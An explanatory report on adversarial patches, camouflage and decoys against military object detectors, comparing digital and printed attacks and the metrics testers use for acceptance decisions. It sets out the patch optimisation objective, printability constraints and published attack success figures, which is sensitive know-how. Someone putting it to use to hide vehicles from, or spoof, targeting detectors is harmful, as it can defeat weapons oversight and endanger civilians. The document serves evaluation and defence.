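# Digital and physical attacks on military object detectors: which test results should count for acceptance

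## Object detectors in military systems and the two ways to attack them

An object detector is a computer model that finds objects in an image. It draws a box around each one and gives the box a class, such as "truck" or "tank", and a confidence score. Armed forces run detectors on video from drones and other cameras to spare people hours of watching and, increasingly, to steer weapons in the last moments of flight.

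An opponent can make a detector fail in two ways. A digital attack changes the pixels of an image after the camera has taken it. A physically realizable attack uses real objects or surfaces, such as a printed sheet, a coat of paint or a plywood dummy, and works only if a camera photographs them. Testers use both methods to measure how well a detector resists attack. Digital tests cost little because they need only stored images and a computer. Physical tests need vehicles, a site, an airborne camera and suitable weather. The results of the two sometimes disagree, which makes it harder to decide whether the detector should enter service.

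### What a detector outputs, and where armies use it

Much of the research concerns YOLOv3, an openly available detector from 2018. For every image, it produces a set of boxes. Each box comes with four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score between 0 and 1 (the estimated probability that the box holds any object) and a probability for the class (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*). Some researchers use objectness as the confidence score. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) does so and gives 0.50 as the usual threshold, below which software discards a box.

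To hide a vehicle, an attacker only needs to push its score below the detection threshold, not to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a car whose score drops from 0.96 to 0.51 still has a box around it on the operator's screen, but at 0.49 the box disappears. Lowering the threshold catches more real vehicles but also causes more false alarms from objects such as sheds and boulders. The right balance depends on the mission. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter written for the US Air Force, a system that picks targets for weapons may need few false alarms even if it misses some vehicles, while a surveillance system may need the reverse.

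In reconnaissance, object detectors help people search long stretches of video for a few vehicles, often on several screens at once. Van Lier and colleagues describe this work as tedious and exhausting. The detector marks candidates and a person looks at them. Detectors also help drones lock on to targets. In Ukraine, the range at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in optimal conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

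Object detectors are also used in terminal guidance, the final several hundred metres before impact. UNITED24 Media, citing a May 2026 Forces News report, describes Ukrainian drones whose software locks onto a vehicle or person and continues the strike despite heavy jamming. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports, citing Ukraine's defence ministry, that onboard computers on the country's long-range drones also take over from manual guidance for the final approach and search live video for military equipment.

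A Russian case from the same summer appears to have involved less human control. Meduza (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, reported on a drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. In the most likely account, an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a gas station, where the software chooses a final target it has learned to recognise, such as propane tanks. Ukrainian experts counted the absence of remote-control antennas on drones of this kind as one sign that they flew autonomously, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. If they are right, nobody could check the detector's box and reject it, so an error that would waste a few seconds of an analyst's time in reconnaissance would determine where the drone strikes.

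### One patch, two routes

The most common attack in the research literature is the adversarial patch. Software optimises a bounded pattern against a model, and the attacker places the pattern on or near an object. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, examined patches meant to hide civilian cars from a YOLOv3 detector trained on overhead images. A program pastes a trial pattern into pictures of cars, reads the highest objectness score, changes the pattern slightly to lower that score, and repeats. To keep the patch usable in the physical world, the program also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

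In a digital attack, a finished pattern for a car's roof might be a block of 200 by 160 pixels. A program opens a stored aerial photograph, scales and rotates the block to fit the roof, and overwrites the pixels there. It then shrinks the whole picture to 256 by 256 pixels and passes it to the detector. The pattern is exactly in place, and its colours are very nearly those the optimiser chose. A tester can repeat this on thousands of pictures without any fieldwork.

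In a physical attack, the attacker prints the same design on a sheet of coated paper about 1.2 metres by 0.8 and fixes it to the car's roof. A camera at the height of a ten-storey building, or on a drone about 60 metres up, films the car, parked or moving, in sunlight or in the shade of a building. The lens blurs the pattern a little, the video encoder discards some fine detail, and the software resizes the frame before the detector receives it. The lighting and each of these later stages can alter the pattern, and the attacker controls hardly any of them once the car is outdoors. Wang and colleagues point out that a digitally pasted patch is sharp and behaves like a light source, because its brightness does not depend on the scene around it, whereas paper is less sharp and reflects whatever light falls on it.

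The two routes also call for different attackers. To alter images inside a working system, someone must reach the camera hardware or its image stream. Van Lier and colleagues list three ways to do this, through a corrupted supplier, an over-the-air software update, or a few minutes alone with the equipment during maintenance. An intelligence service or an insider could do that. If a person is watching the same video, the changes must also escape notice, so the attacker would prefer faint changes across the whole frame to a brightly colored patch on a roof. The physical route requires only access to the scene, which a crew trying to hide its vehicle already has.

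The National Academies make a similar distinction for the Air Force's red teams, the testers who play the adversary. They want one set of exercises in which the adversary breaks into the system and another in which the adversary can use only camouflage, concealment and denial.

A digital test can represent two quite different threats, and the test report should make clear which one is meant. Changing stored pixels closely matches what an intruder in the image stream would do. Pasting a pattern into a photograph only approximates an attack that uses a printed sheet on a roof, because it leaves out the effects of the printer, the weather and the camera.

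### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Most attacks are meant to cause either a missed target, where the detector draws no box around a real vehicle in view, or a false target, where it draws a box around something that is not the object on its label. An attacker can also shift a box or change its class, but for a weapon the result is usually a missed or false target. Patches in the published trials are mostly meant to cause missed targets. So is adversarial camouflage, which spreads an optimised pattern over most of an object's surface, so the pattern is more likely to face the camera from any side. A decoy is an object built so that a detector or a person mistakes it for a target. It draws fire and attention, and it needs no optimisation if it looks enough like a tank.

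Detectors sometimes miss real targets and detect false ones even when nobody is attacking them. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. The institute treats this as a glitch in the lock-on mode, and there is no sign that the vehicle's crew caused it. Testers have to account for such failures before they attribute any to an attack.

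How well an attack works also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's design and its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and can optimise the attack directly against it. A black-box attacker has neither and must either send the model images and study its outputs or build the attack on another model and hope that it transfers. In practice, many cases fall in between. Wang and colleagues tested a detector that its developers had fine-tuned from an existing model by training it further on local images. The detector gave cars an average score of 0.96 on clean pictures. Pasting in a patch optimised against only the original model lowered the average to 0.36, well under the threshold, and a patch optimised against the fine-tuned detector lowered it to 0.14.

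That result somewhat overstates the attack's strength, because the detector was a descendant of the model used to make the patch and the researchers let the attacker train on the defender's pictures. When they tried the YOLOv3 patch on a much smaller detector of a newer design, also fine-tuned, the score fell only from 0.66 to 0.55, which still counts as a detection.

Analysts disagree about whether real opponents will know enough about a model to attack it this way. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in the RAND Corporation study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, judged many attacks designed to hide objects infeasible in operations because they demand too much knowledge of the model and rely on impractical ways of reaching it. In their view, ordinary concealment is often cheaper and works better. The National Academies likewise consider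 attacks that need unimpeded access to a model unlikely to succeed against a properly protected system, but add that an attack built on a more accessible model may also work on the protected one.

The case for relying on secrecy is weaker for weapons that fly into enemy territory, where they can be captured. Ukrainian officials told reporters that some of the Russian drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found the object-recognition code unencrypted and readable. The Insider adds that the code showed which categories of object the system had learned to attack. A list of categories reveals far less than a full set of weights, but an opponent could use it to decide what to imitate and what to hide. Van Lier and colleagues also expect that an attacker could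 obtain a whole model by reverse engineering captured hardware. RAND's point about cost still applies. If a net or a dummy works as well and more cheaply, an opponent will use that instead, and a test programme that covers only optimised patterns will miss it.

### What an acceptance decision has to settle

An acceptance decision is a ruling by an authority, such as a defence ministry or its testing office, that a particular system may enter service for a particular use. The test results the authority relies on are its acceptance evidence. Under US Directive 3000.09, which the National Academies quote, the Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates whether autonomous weapons have met testing standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

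Average accuracy on ordinary images is not enough to show that a detector will work against an opponent. The average weights each condition by how often it appears in the test images, so if a detector does badly in fog and one picture in fifty shows fog, the average hardly moves. That is reasonable for most purposes, because fog does not form in response to a drone. An opponent, however, may deliberately create the conditions in which the detector fails. Suppose a detector finds 99 of every 100 vehicles in ordinary footage but almost none that carry a certain pattern. If no test image contains the pattern, the detector scores 99%. Once the opponent has printed enough sheets of the pattern for its vehicles, the same detector's rate in the field is close to zero.

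Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned detector comes close to this. On clean test images it separated cars from everything else perfectly, with an average precision of 1.00, though the test set was only 63 pictures from one fixed camera above one street. With a printed patch on the roof, the average score for a car fell to 0.38. The scores varied widely, so some cars would still have crossed the threshold. No one could have predicted these effects from the clean result.

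In that study the cheaper digital test would have been enough, since the pasted patch gave 0.36 and the printed one 0.38. In Woo and Lee's study, the digital and physical tests ranked the attacks differently. In stored images, strips laid around the car cut the objectness score by 86% on average, compared with 73% for a patch on its roof. With printed patterns on a side street, the roof patch worked better. It left between 20 and 34% of the normal score, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving, while the strips left 43% in one case and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suspect that the strips work only when they lie in just the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it.

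The two halves of their comparison may not use identical patterns, since they credit the printed results to a trial that Du and colleagues published in 2022. Even so, a tester with only the stored images would have warned the authority about the strips, while a tester on the street would have warned it about the roof. The authority has to decide which kind of test to believe when the results conflict.

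## How attack success is counted

The percentages for the roof patch and the strips in Woo and Lee's comparison come from two formulas. For stored images, the percentage is the average fall in the detector's score. For the side street, it compares the average score in one set of video frames with the average in another set. Neither formula gives the share of cars that the detector missed. Test reports use several such measures, and a patch can look strong on one and weak on another.

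### Missed vehicles

A tester has to decide what counts as a detection before counting misses. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box normally counts as a detection if it has the right class, a score above the threshold and an IoU of at least 0.5.

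The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of vehicles that the attack hides. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, compute it only over "attackable" vehicles, those that the detector finds when no attack is present:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attackable vehicles missed under attack}}{\text{all attackable vehicles}}$$

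Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 trucks in clean images, and 60 of those 80 once the trucks carry patches. The attack success rate (ASR) is 20/80, or 25%. A tester who divided all 40 misses by 100 would report 40%, wrongly counting 20 trucks that the detector had missed even without patches. If the detector finds no trucks in the clean images, Shrestha and colleagues call the rate undefined. Reporting it as zero would make the detector look perfectly resistant to the attack.

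The overlap rule can exaggerate an attack's success. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, pasted patches onto pedestrians in photographs. The detector drew several small boxes on some people, or one box around the upper body. No box reached an IoU of 0.5, so the usual rule counted these people as missed, although a self-driving car would still have braked for them. Cao and colleagues count a person as hidden only if no box touches them. When they tried an existing attack on a detector it was not built for, the success rate was 52% under the usual rule and 36% under theirs. However, their measure also counts by picture, and a picture counts as a success if even one person in it is hidden. For another pair of detectors, this made their rate higher than the usual one, at 35% against 30%.

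Whether a misplaced box counts as a failure depends on what the detector is for. An analyst who sees a box around half a truck will look at the truck. Software that steers a drone towards the middle of the box may need a more accurate one. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, therefore sort failures into three kinds: no box, a box on the patch, and a box somewhere else. They pasted patches onto images of people and tested eleven models. With the two YOLO detectors, at least 93% of failures on familiar kinds of image were missing boxes. A detector that searches for objects described in words failed differently on street scenes from a moving car. The patch defeated it in 40% of cases, but the detector drew no box in only 1.4%. In the other failures it drew a box in the wrong place, which later software may be unable to tell from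 a correct one.

The required overlap (IoU) can affect the measured failure rate as much as the patch does. With the same patch and pictures, a model in the same study that outputs box coordinates as text failed 20% of the time at an IoU of 0.5 and 96% of the time at 0.9.

### Average precision

Eight of the nine earlier patch attacks that Cao and colleagues list reported mean average precision (mAP). It combines two quantities:

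$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all boxes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

Precision and recall both depend on the detection threshold. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the object classes. The attack's effect is mAP on clean images minus mAP on attacked ones.

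*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, lists vanished targets, false alarms and shifted boxes as causes of a drop in mAP. A patch could therefore lower mAP by adding false boxes around a truck that the detector still finds. mAP also covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, whereas a fielded detector usually runs at one.

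### Scores with and without the patch

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, who ran the trial with printed patches on the side street, wanted measures that follow the objectness score directly. For stored images they introduced the average objectness reduction rate (AORR). If car *i* scores $s_i$ in the clean picture and $\tilde{s}_i$ in the same picture with a patch, then over *n* cars

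$$\text{AORR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\tilde{s}_i}{s_i}$$

A higher AORR means a stronger attack. Calculating it requires two pictures of each car that differ only in the patch. A program can easily produce such pairs. Woo and Lee point out that outdoors, the viewpoint, the light, the car's position and the camera's motion all change slightly between the two recordings. On the side street, Du and colleagues had 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without, so most of the patched frames could not have had an unpatched counterpart.

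For printed patches they used the objectness score ratio (OSR), which needs no pairs:

$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{mean score over frames with the patch}}{\text{mean score over frames without it}}$$

A lower OSR means a stronger attack. AORR averages the individual percentage reductions, while OSR divides the mean score under attack by the mean clean score. The gap between an AORR of 86% and an OSR of 0.43, a 57% reduction, therefore can't be attributed to printing and weather alone. For example, if two cars have clean scores of 0.9 and 0.5 that fall to 0.45 and 0.05 under attack, the individual reductions are 50% and 90%, so AORR is 70%. The mean score falls from 0.70 to 0.25, so OSR is 0.36, a reduction of 64%. The two results differ by six percentage points, although they come from the same four scores, because AORR gives both cars equal weight, whereas OSR gives more weight to the car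 with the higher clean score.

Neither measure shows whether the box disappeared. Suppose a car averages 0.95 without a patch and the OSR is 0.75. The patched score might be about 0.71 in every frame, in which case a detector with a threshold of 0.5 never loses the car. It might also be 0.95 in three quarters of the frames and zero in the rest. The normalised detection rate (NDR) separates these cases. For a threshold τ,

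$$\text{NDR}_\tau = \frac{\text{share of patched frames with a score of at least } \tau}{\text{share of clean frames with a score of at least } \tau}$$

The first car has an NDR of 1 and the second an NDR of 0.75. Du and colleagues plot NDR over a range of thresholds, which helps readers whose own system uses a threshold other than 0.5.

### When two measures disagree

Woo and Lee optimised one roof patch on ordinary images and another on images with added rain, fog, snow and changes in light and season. They then pasted both patches into the same stored photographs. Without a patch, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 56.22%.

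| Patch on the roof | mAP (lower = stronger attack) | AORR (higher = stronger attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 20.01% | 29.06% |
| Optimised without weather effects | 5.98% | 72.59% |
| Optimised with weather effects | 4.10% | 53.76% |

In Woo and Lee's tests, the patch trained with weather effects is the stronger of the two by mAP but clearly the weaker by AORR. The same reversal appears in all six of their comparisons, which cover three placements and two sets of test images. Woo and Lee conclude from AORR that weather training does not help the attacker, but mAP would have supported the opposite conclusion.

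They note that thresholds, the removal of duplicate boxes and shifts in box position can all affect mAP, but do not establish which of these caused the reversal. The two measures need not conflict. When Du and colleagues computed both average precision and AORR for their own patches, training without weather effects did better on both. If a test report gives only one measure, readers cannot tell whether the ranking would hold under the other. For acceptance, the miss rate at the threshold the system will use is more informative than either.

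### The effect of covering the roof

The random pattern in the table was not designed as an attack, but it cut mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the patch optimised without weather effects. By that measure, most of the patch's effect came from putting something on the roof. In Du and colleagues' car park images, a random roof pattern lowered scores by 51% on average, compared with 88% for the best optimised patch.

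A size-matched control is an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place. Shrestha and colleagues pair every attack with one, using the ordinary cargo design from which their optimised decals started, and subtract:

$$\text{net success} = \text{ASR}_{\text{attack}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

Researchers placed two-metre decals on three simulated civilian vehicles (a box truck and two pickups) in 2,534 computer-generated aerial views. One decal used a generic set of colours, and the other used colours measured from a real printer.

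| Detector | Raw success, generic / printer colours | Control | Net success, generic / printer colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.032 / 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.021 / 0.018 |
| RetinaNet | 0.053 / 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.019 / 0.017 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.063 / 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.026 / 0.005 |
| FCOS | 0.068 / 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.019 / 0.004 |

Raw success ranged from 0.029 to 0.068, and the controls scored 0.011 to 0.049. Subtracting the control left at most 0.026, or fewer than three vehicle views in a hundred. The control accounted for between about a third and about nine tenths of the raw figure. In the examples that Shrestha and colleagues show, the attack succeeded only narrowly. The detector's confidence scores fell from 0.57–0.90 to 0.42–0.49, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 would still have detected those vehicles.

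Net success also depends on which control the tester subtracts. Against one model in the study, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, the printer-colour decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases, the unoptimised cargo design in 0.1%, and a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%. The decal's net success is therefore 12.6 percentage points with the cargo design as the control, but 4.5 points with the grey square.

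Subtraction also understates how well a patch's design works on the objects that a plain sheet fails to hide. If a plain sheet hides 40 of 100 trucks and a patch hides the same 40 and 40 more, net success is 40%, but the design hid two thirds of the 60 trucks that the sheet left visible. Liang and colleagues therefore count an attack only on images where the model still finds the person behind a grey patch. This again requires matched images, so it suits digital tests better than outdoor ones.

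Net success measures how much the optimised design adds, which is useful for research and bears on what an opponent would bother to make. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, an earlier RAND trial, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that a patch should outperform print-outs of other objects or textures. An authority also needs the raw rate and the control rate. If a plain sheet hides 40% of trucks, net success may be low, but the detector is still unfit for use against an opponent who can cover trucks with sheets.

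### Decoys

None of these success rates works for a decoy, because there is no real vehicle to miss. The tester has to count false alarms instead. The radar study uses false positives per image:

$$\text{FPPI} = \frac{\text{false boxes}}{\text{images}}$$

That figure includes boxes on boulders and sheds, so the tester also needs footage of the same site without the decoys. It also rises with the number of decoys in view and does not show how many worked. A rate per decoy avoids both problems. *DisPatch* (2025), a study of defences, counts success this way for photographs of printed patches that create false objects. An attack succeeds if at least one wrong box scores above 0.3 and has an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch. In the untargeted version, the box can be of any class.

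Counting any detection as a success is too generous for a dummy tank, because a box labelled "shed" would not draw fire. A military test should count a decoy as successful only if the detector assigns it a class that the system would attack, at the system's own confidence threshold. Decoys and hidden vehicles also need separate totals, since an opponent may park both in the same field and a single mAP figure would mix the two effects.

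### Frames, tracks and engagements

Testers can count attack success in a video by frame, track or engagement. A frame is one picture. A track is a run of detections that software has joined as one vehicle. An engagement is one complete attempt by the system to do its job, such as a single attack flight.

In an invented example, a drone flies towards four parked trucks with patches on their roofs and films them for ten seconds at 25 frames a second, which gives 250 views of each truck and 1,000 in all. On an earlier flight without patches, the detector found every truck in every frame. With the patches, it misses truck A in all 250 frames, truck B in 200, truck C in 150 and truck D in 100.

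- **By frame**, the detector misses 700 of 1,000 views, so the attack succeeds 70% of the time.
- **By track**, the software needs ten detections in a row to register a vehicle. Trucks B, C and D each have such a run, and only A stays hidden. The attack succeeds for one truck in four, or 25%.
- **By engagement**, the drone has to hold one truck until impact. The 100 missed views of truck D all come at the start, when the drone is far away. The drone then locks on to D and hits it, so the attack succeeds in none of one engagement.

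If the 100 missed views of truck D fall in the last four seconds instead, the drone locks on early, then loses the truck and flies past it, too late to choose another target. The frame and track figures stay the same, but the attack now succeeds in one engagement out of one.

The right rule for combining results across vehicles in a picture also depends on the task. Cao and colleagues count a picture as a success for the attacker if the detector misses even one pedestrian, because a car that fails to detect someone may kill them. A drone hunting a convoy, however, may need to detect only one truck to strike.

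Frame counts also depend on the flight path. If a patch works only from overhead, a pilot who circles above the truck will record a higher success rate than one who approaches from the side. *AdvScene* (2026), which rebuilds a real scene in three dimensions and renders it from new positions, therefore reports success separately for each range of viewing conditions.

Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 1,000 frames hold far less information than 1,000 separate trials. Shrestha and colleagues therefore treat the vehicle as the independent unit when they calculate uncertainty, which reduces their sample size from 2,534 views to three vehicles. The invented video's 1,000 views of trucks show only four vehicles in one engagement.

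## Attacks on stored images

Pasting a finished pattern into stored images is simple, but producing the pattern requires a long calculation with many settings. Two testers who attack the same detector with different settings can reach opposite conclusions about it.

### What the software optimises

An attacker makes a patch by adjusting its pixels until the detector stops finding vehicles. The process resembles training a detector, except that the pixels change instead of the detector's weights. Du and colleagues start with random colours. After each trial on a training picture, their software calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would alter the detector's score, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

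Averaged over the training pictures, the software minimises

$$L(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_k s_k\big(x,t(P)\big)\Big]+\delta\,\text{NPS}(P)+\gamma\,\text{TV}(P)$$

Here *P* is the pattern, *x* is a training picture and *t* is a random transformation of the pattern. The score $s_k$ is the objectness of the detector's *k*-th candidate box once the transformed pattern is in the picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and transformations.

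The maximum score matters because a detector proposes many overlapping boxes for one car, and a single box above the threshold reveals it. If three boxes score 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, the software tries to lower only the 0.95 until another box becomes the highest. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) instead use the mean score of all detected objects, so every aircraft contributes to each correction. They report that this speeds up the optimisation and strengthens the patch. But the mean can be misleading. If three aircraft each score 0.9 and the patch lowers two of them to 0.1, the mean falls to 0.37 even though the third is as visible as before.

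The random transformations simulate conditions the attacker can't control. Du and colleagues rotate the pattern by up to 20 degrees either way and vary its size, brightness, contrast and noise. A pattern that works at only one size and angle gets a poor average score, so the software favours patterns that work across the whole range. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. Hartnett and colleagues left it out for most of their patches, and in the example they show, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size made the attack fail. They then added random resizing when optimising some patches, but it did not improve their results.

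The other two terms keep the pattern printable:

$$\text{NPS}(P)=\sum_{u,v}\min_{c\in C}\lVert p_{u,v}-c\rVert,\qquad \text{TV}(P)=\sum_{u,v}\sqrt{(p_{u,v}-p_{u+1,v})^2+(p_{u,v}-p_{u,v+1})^2}$$

The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far each pixel $p_{u,v}$ is from the nearest colour in a list *C* of printable colours. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in each colour channel, which penalises fine speckle that a camera would blur away. The weights δ and γ, which Du and colleagues set to 0.01 and 2.5, determine how much these penalties count against the attack.

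The choice of weights can change the result a great deal. Woo and Lee varied only the smoothness weight γ while optimising strips to lie around a car. The strips lowered the objectness score by an average of 33% with no smoothness penalty, 81% with a weight of 1, and 47% with a weight of 40, which produced a nearly uniform colour. The weak result with no penalty is harder to explain than the one at 40, because the optimiser could still have produced any of the smooth patterns. It must have settled on a poor pattern, perhaps one that overfitted the training images. A tester who had tried only a weight of zero would have rated the detector as far more robust than it was.

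### Results on overhead detectors

Early work on overhead imagery was entirely digital. In 2020 den Hollander and colleagues fooled aircraft detectors with simulated patches that they never printed. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten published patches into satellite pictures at random sizes and positions, and trained a second detector to find them, to see whether the patches themselves would stand out. On 1,029 test pictures, this detector scored 0.999 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The result shows that a patch that hides an aircraft from one model can reveal it to another. It doesn't show that the second detector would find a new patch design, because the detector had already seen all ten in training.

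In 2026, Woo and Lee recalculated Du and colleagues' digital results, and their numbers for cars were close to the originals. The figures below are average objectness reduction rates (AORR) on clear pictures of the side street.

| Pattern | Du and colleagues | Woo and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised strips around the car | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| Optimised roof patch | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| Random strips | 22.0% | 20.7% |
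| Random roof patch | 29.0% | 29.1% |

The optimised patterns clearly work better than random ones, but the two teams' agreement covers a narrow case because both attacked only YOLOv3, with full access to its weights. Du and colleagues also optimised their side-street patterns on 780 pictures taken from one building and tested them on 63 more from the same place. Their results therefore apply to an attacker who knows the model, the street and the camera position.

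Lian and colleagues tried a wider range of detectors, making one patch for each of ten aircraft detectors and testing every patch on all ten. The table gives the average precision (AP) for six of the detectors with the patch on the aircraft, where 100% is the detector's own output on clean pictures.

| Detector | Random noise patch | Patch made for this detector | Patches made for the other nine |
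|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94% | 6% | 9–66% |
| SSD | 76% | 25% | 29–48% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81% | 33% | 30–69% |
| YOLOv5n | 95% | 84% | 75–85% |
| YOLOv5x | 97% | 74% | 75–92% |
| Swin Transformer | 89% | 74% | 79–86% |

The paper's abstract gives a drop in average precision of up to 87.86 points. This is the difference between the noise patch and the optimised patch on YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model in the set. The difference is 23 points on YOLOv5x and 15 on the Swin Transformer, so a reader who saw only the abstract's figure would badly overestimate the attack's effect on the newer models.

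When Lian and colleagues put the patch beside the aircraft instead of on it, YOLOv5n kept only 39% of its average precision and the Swin Transformer kept 58%. They ran no noise control for that placement, reasoning that a patch beside the aircraft covers nothing. But a bright random square there might still disturb a detector, as the random strips around cars did, so part of the drop may not come from the patch's design.

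The metric behind a reported result also needs checking. Zhang and colleagues report that digital patches reduced detection rates to nearly zero on three overhead models, but a note to their report defines "detection rate" as mean average precision. Hartnett and colleagues, from the same research team, also published recall for these models. On the model trained to find Humvees, the larger patch cut mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, but recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found most of the Humvees. On a model trained on civilian cars, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, so the detector missed nearly all the cars. A random patch of the same size reduced recall on that model to 0.38.

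Hartnett and colleagues maximised the detector's total error rather than minimising the score of the vehicle's box, which helps to explain the Humvee result. Software can raise total error by filling the patch with false boxes, which sharply lowers precision but leaves recall unchanged. The recall figure may overstate what an operator would see, because the standard they used counts up to 100 boxes per picture, and some of the boxes on the Humvees may have scored too low to appear on the operator's screen. Even so, 0.02 does not mean that the patch hid 98% of the Humvees.

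More recent work on overhead detectors gives much lower figures. Shrestha and colleagues simulated decals that rarely hid a vehicle from any of four detectors. They had full access to one of the four, RetinaNet, and made six decals for it, from three random starts with each of two colour sets. Each succeeded in 5.1 to 5.6% of cases, against 3.4% for the unoptimised control, so the low rate was not due to one unlucky run. The detector alone does not explain the low rate, because the decals also had to fit a two-metre panel, stay close to an ordinary cargo design and work from many heights and angles on vehicles the optimiser had never seen. Du and colleagues set far looser requirements for theirs. Liang and colleagues' street scenes also showed that newer models are not safe in general.

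### How much the attacker has to know

All of these attackers could read the weights of at least one model. Zhang and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less. They trained a small image classifier that correctly labeled 73% of clean images, and attacked it five times, with different inside knowledge each time. When the attacker lacked the weights, they trained a substitute model and built the attack on that.

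| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 |
| The design and the training data | 10% | 63 |
| The training data only | 16% | 57 |
| The design only | 15% | 58 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

The images fell evenly into ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%. Every attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to near that level, and complete secrecy raised accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

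The researchers also tested a defence against stolen weights. The defender splits the training data among several models, uses one, and switches to another if the first one's weights leak. Models trained on a third of the data scored 10 to 12% against an attacker with no inside knowledge, worse than the 18% of a single model trained on all of it.

None of these results can substitute for testing a fielded detector. The pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels, and each showed a single object. The three-layer classifier gave each picture one label and drew no bounding boxes. The attacker changed every pixel, which only someone with access to the image stream could do. The pictures were also very similar, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the attacker's substitute model unusually close to the real one. They warn that results will vary from case to case, and recommend that the Pentagon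 run the same kind of test on its production models.

Lian and colleagues' results suggest that the success of a black-box attack varies widely with the model the attacker uses as a substitute for the target. Patches made for other models left YOLOv2 with 9 to 66% of its average precision. The most effective of these patches did almost as well as one made with access to YOLOv2, while the least effective left the detector mostly working. A test report that describes an attack only as "black-box" therefore omits the most important detail, which is the substitute model used.

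### One pattern for each picture, or one for all

An attacker with access to the image stream can make a new pattern for every picture, while one who puts a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof has to use the same pattern throughout. Shrestha and colleagues measured the difference between these attacks on 24 rendered frames that showed two pickup trucks from almost directly above. They attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel as vehicle or something else. They counted an attack as successful if the IoU between the area labelled "vehicle" and the true vehicle area fell below 0.5.

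| Patch | Success on 24 frames | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| One printable patch for all pictures | 0.417 | 3.0% |
| One patch for all pictures, any pixels allowed | 0.583 | 6.5% |
| A new printable patch for each frame | 1.000 | 26.2% |
| A new patch for each frame, any pixels allowed | 1.000 | 47.0% |

Patches fitted to a single frame always succeeded, and they hid much of the truck beyond their own edges. The single printable patch succeeded on 10 of 24 favourable frames and hid little more than the area it covered. Across all attackable views, the unrestricted patch succeeded in 26.5% of cases and the printable patch in 12.7%.

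To check whether the single patch did badly because the trucks were unfamiliar, Shrestha and colleagues scored an unrestricted patch on the same pictures they had used to make it. It removed 3.3% of the vehicle pixels outside its edges, compared with 2.2% on new vehicles. The single patch did badly mainly because one design had to work for every vehicle, height and position.

The paper calls the per-frame patches, each optimised for a single image, "an upper bound, not an attack". That is right for a decal, since a printed sheet can't change as the drone moves. For an intruder who can alter the image stream, the per-frame result is closer to a real threat, though the computing would be heavy. Each patch took 300 rounds of optimisation, so live video at 25 frames a second would need 7,500 rounds a second. The comparison also covers only one segmentation model and two trucks, and a detector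 that draws boxes might give different rates. Readers of test reports should check how many images each patch had to work on, because a picture of a vehicle that vanishes completely may come from a patch made for that image alone.

### When the optimiser is at fault

An attack can also fail because the optimiser never found an effective pattern. Shrestha and colleagues saw this with the segmentation model UPerNet-Swin-T. Even with full access to its weights, their patch succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% for the unoptimised control. Taken at face value, this result would mean that this type of model is practically immune.

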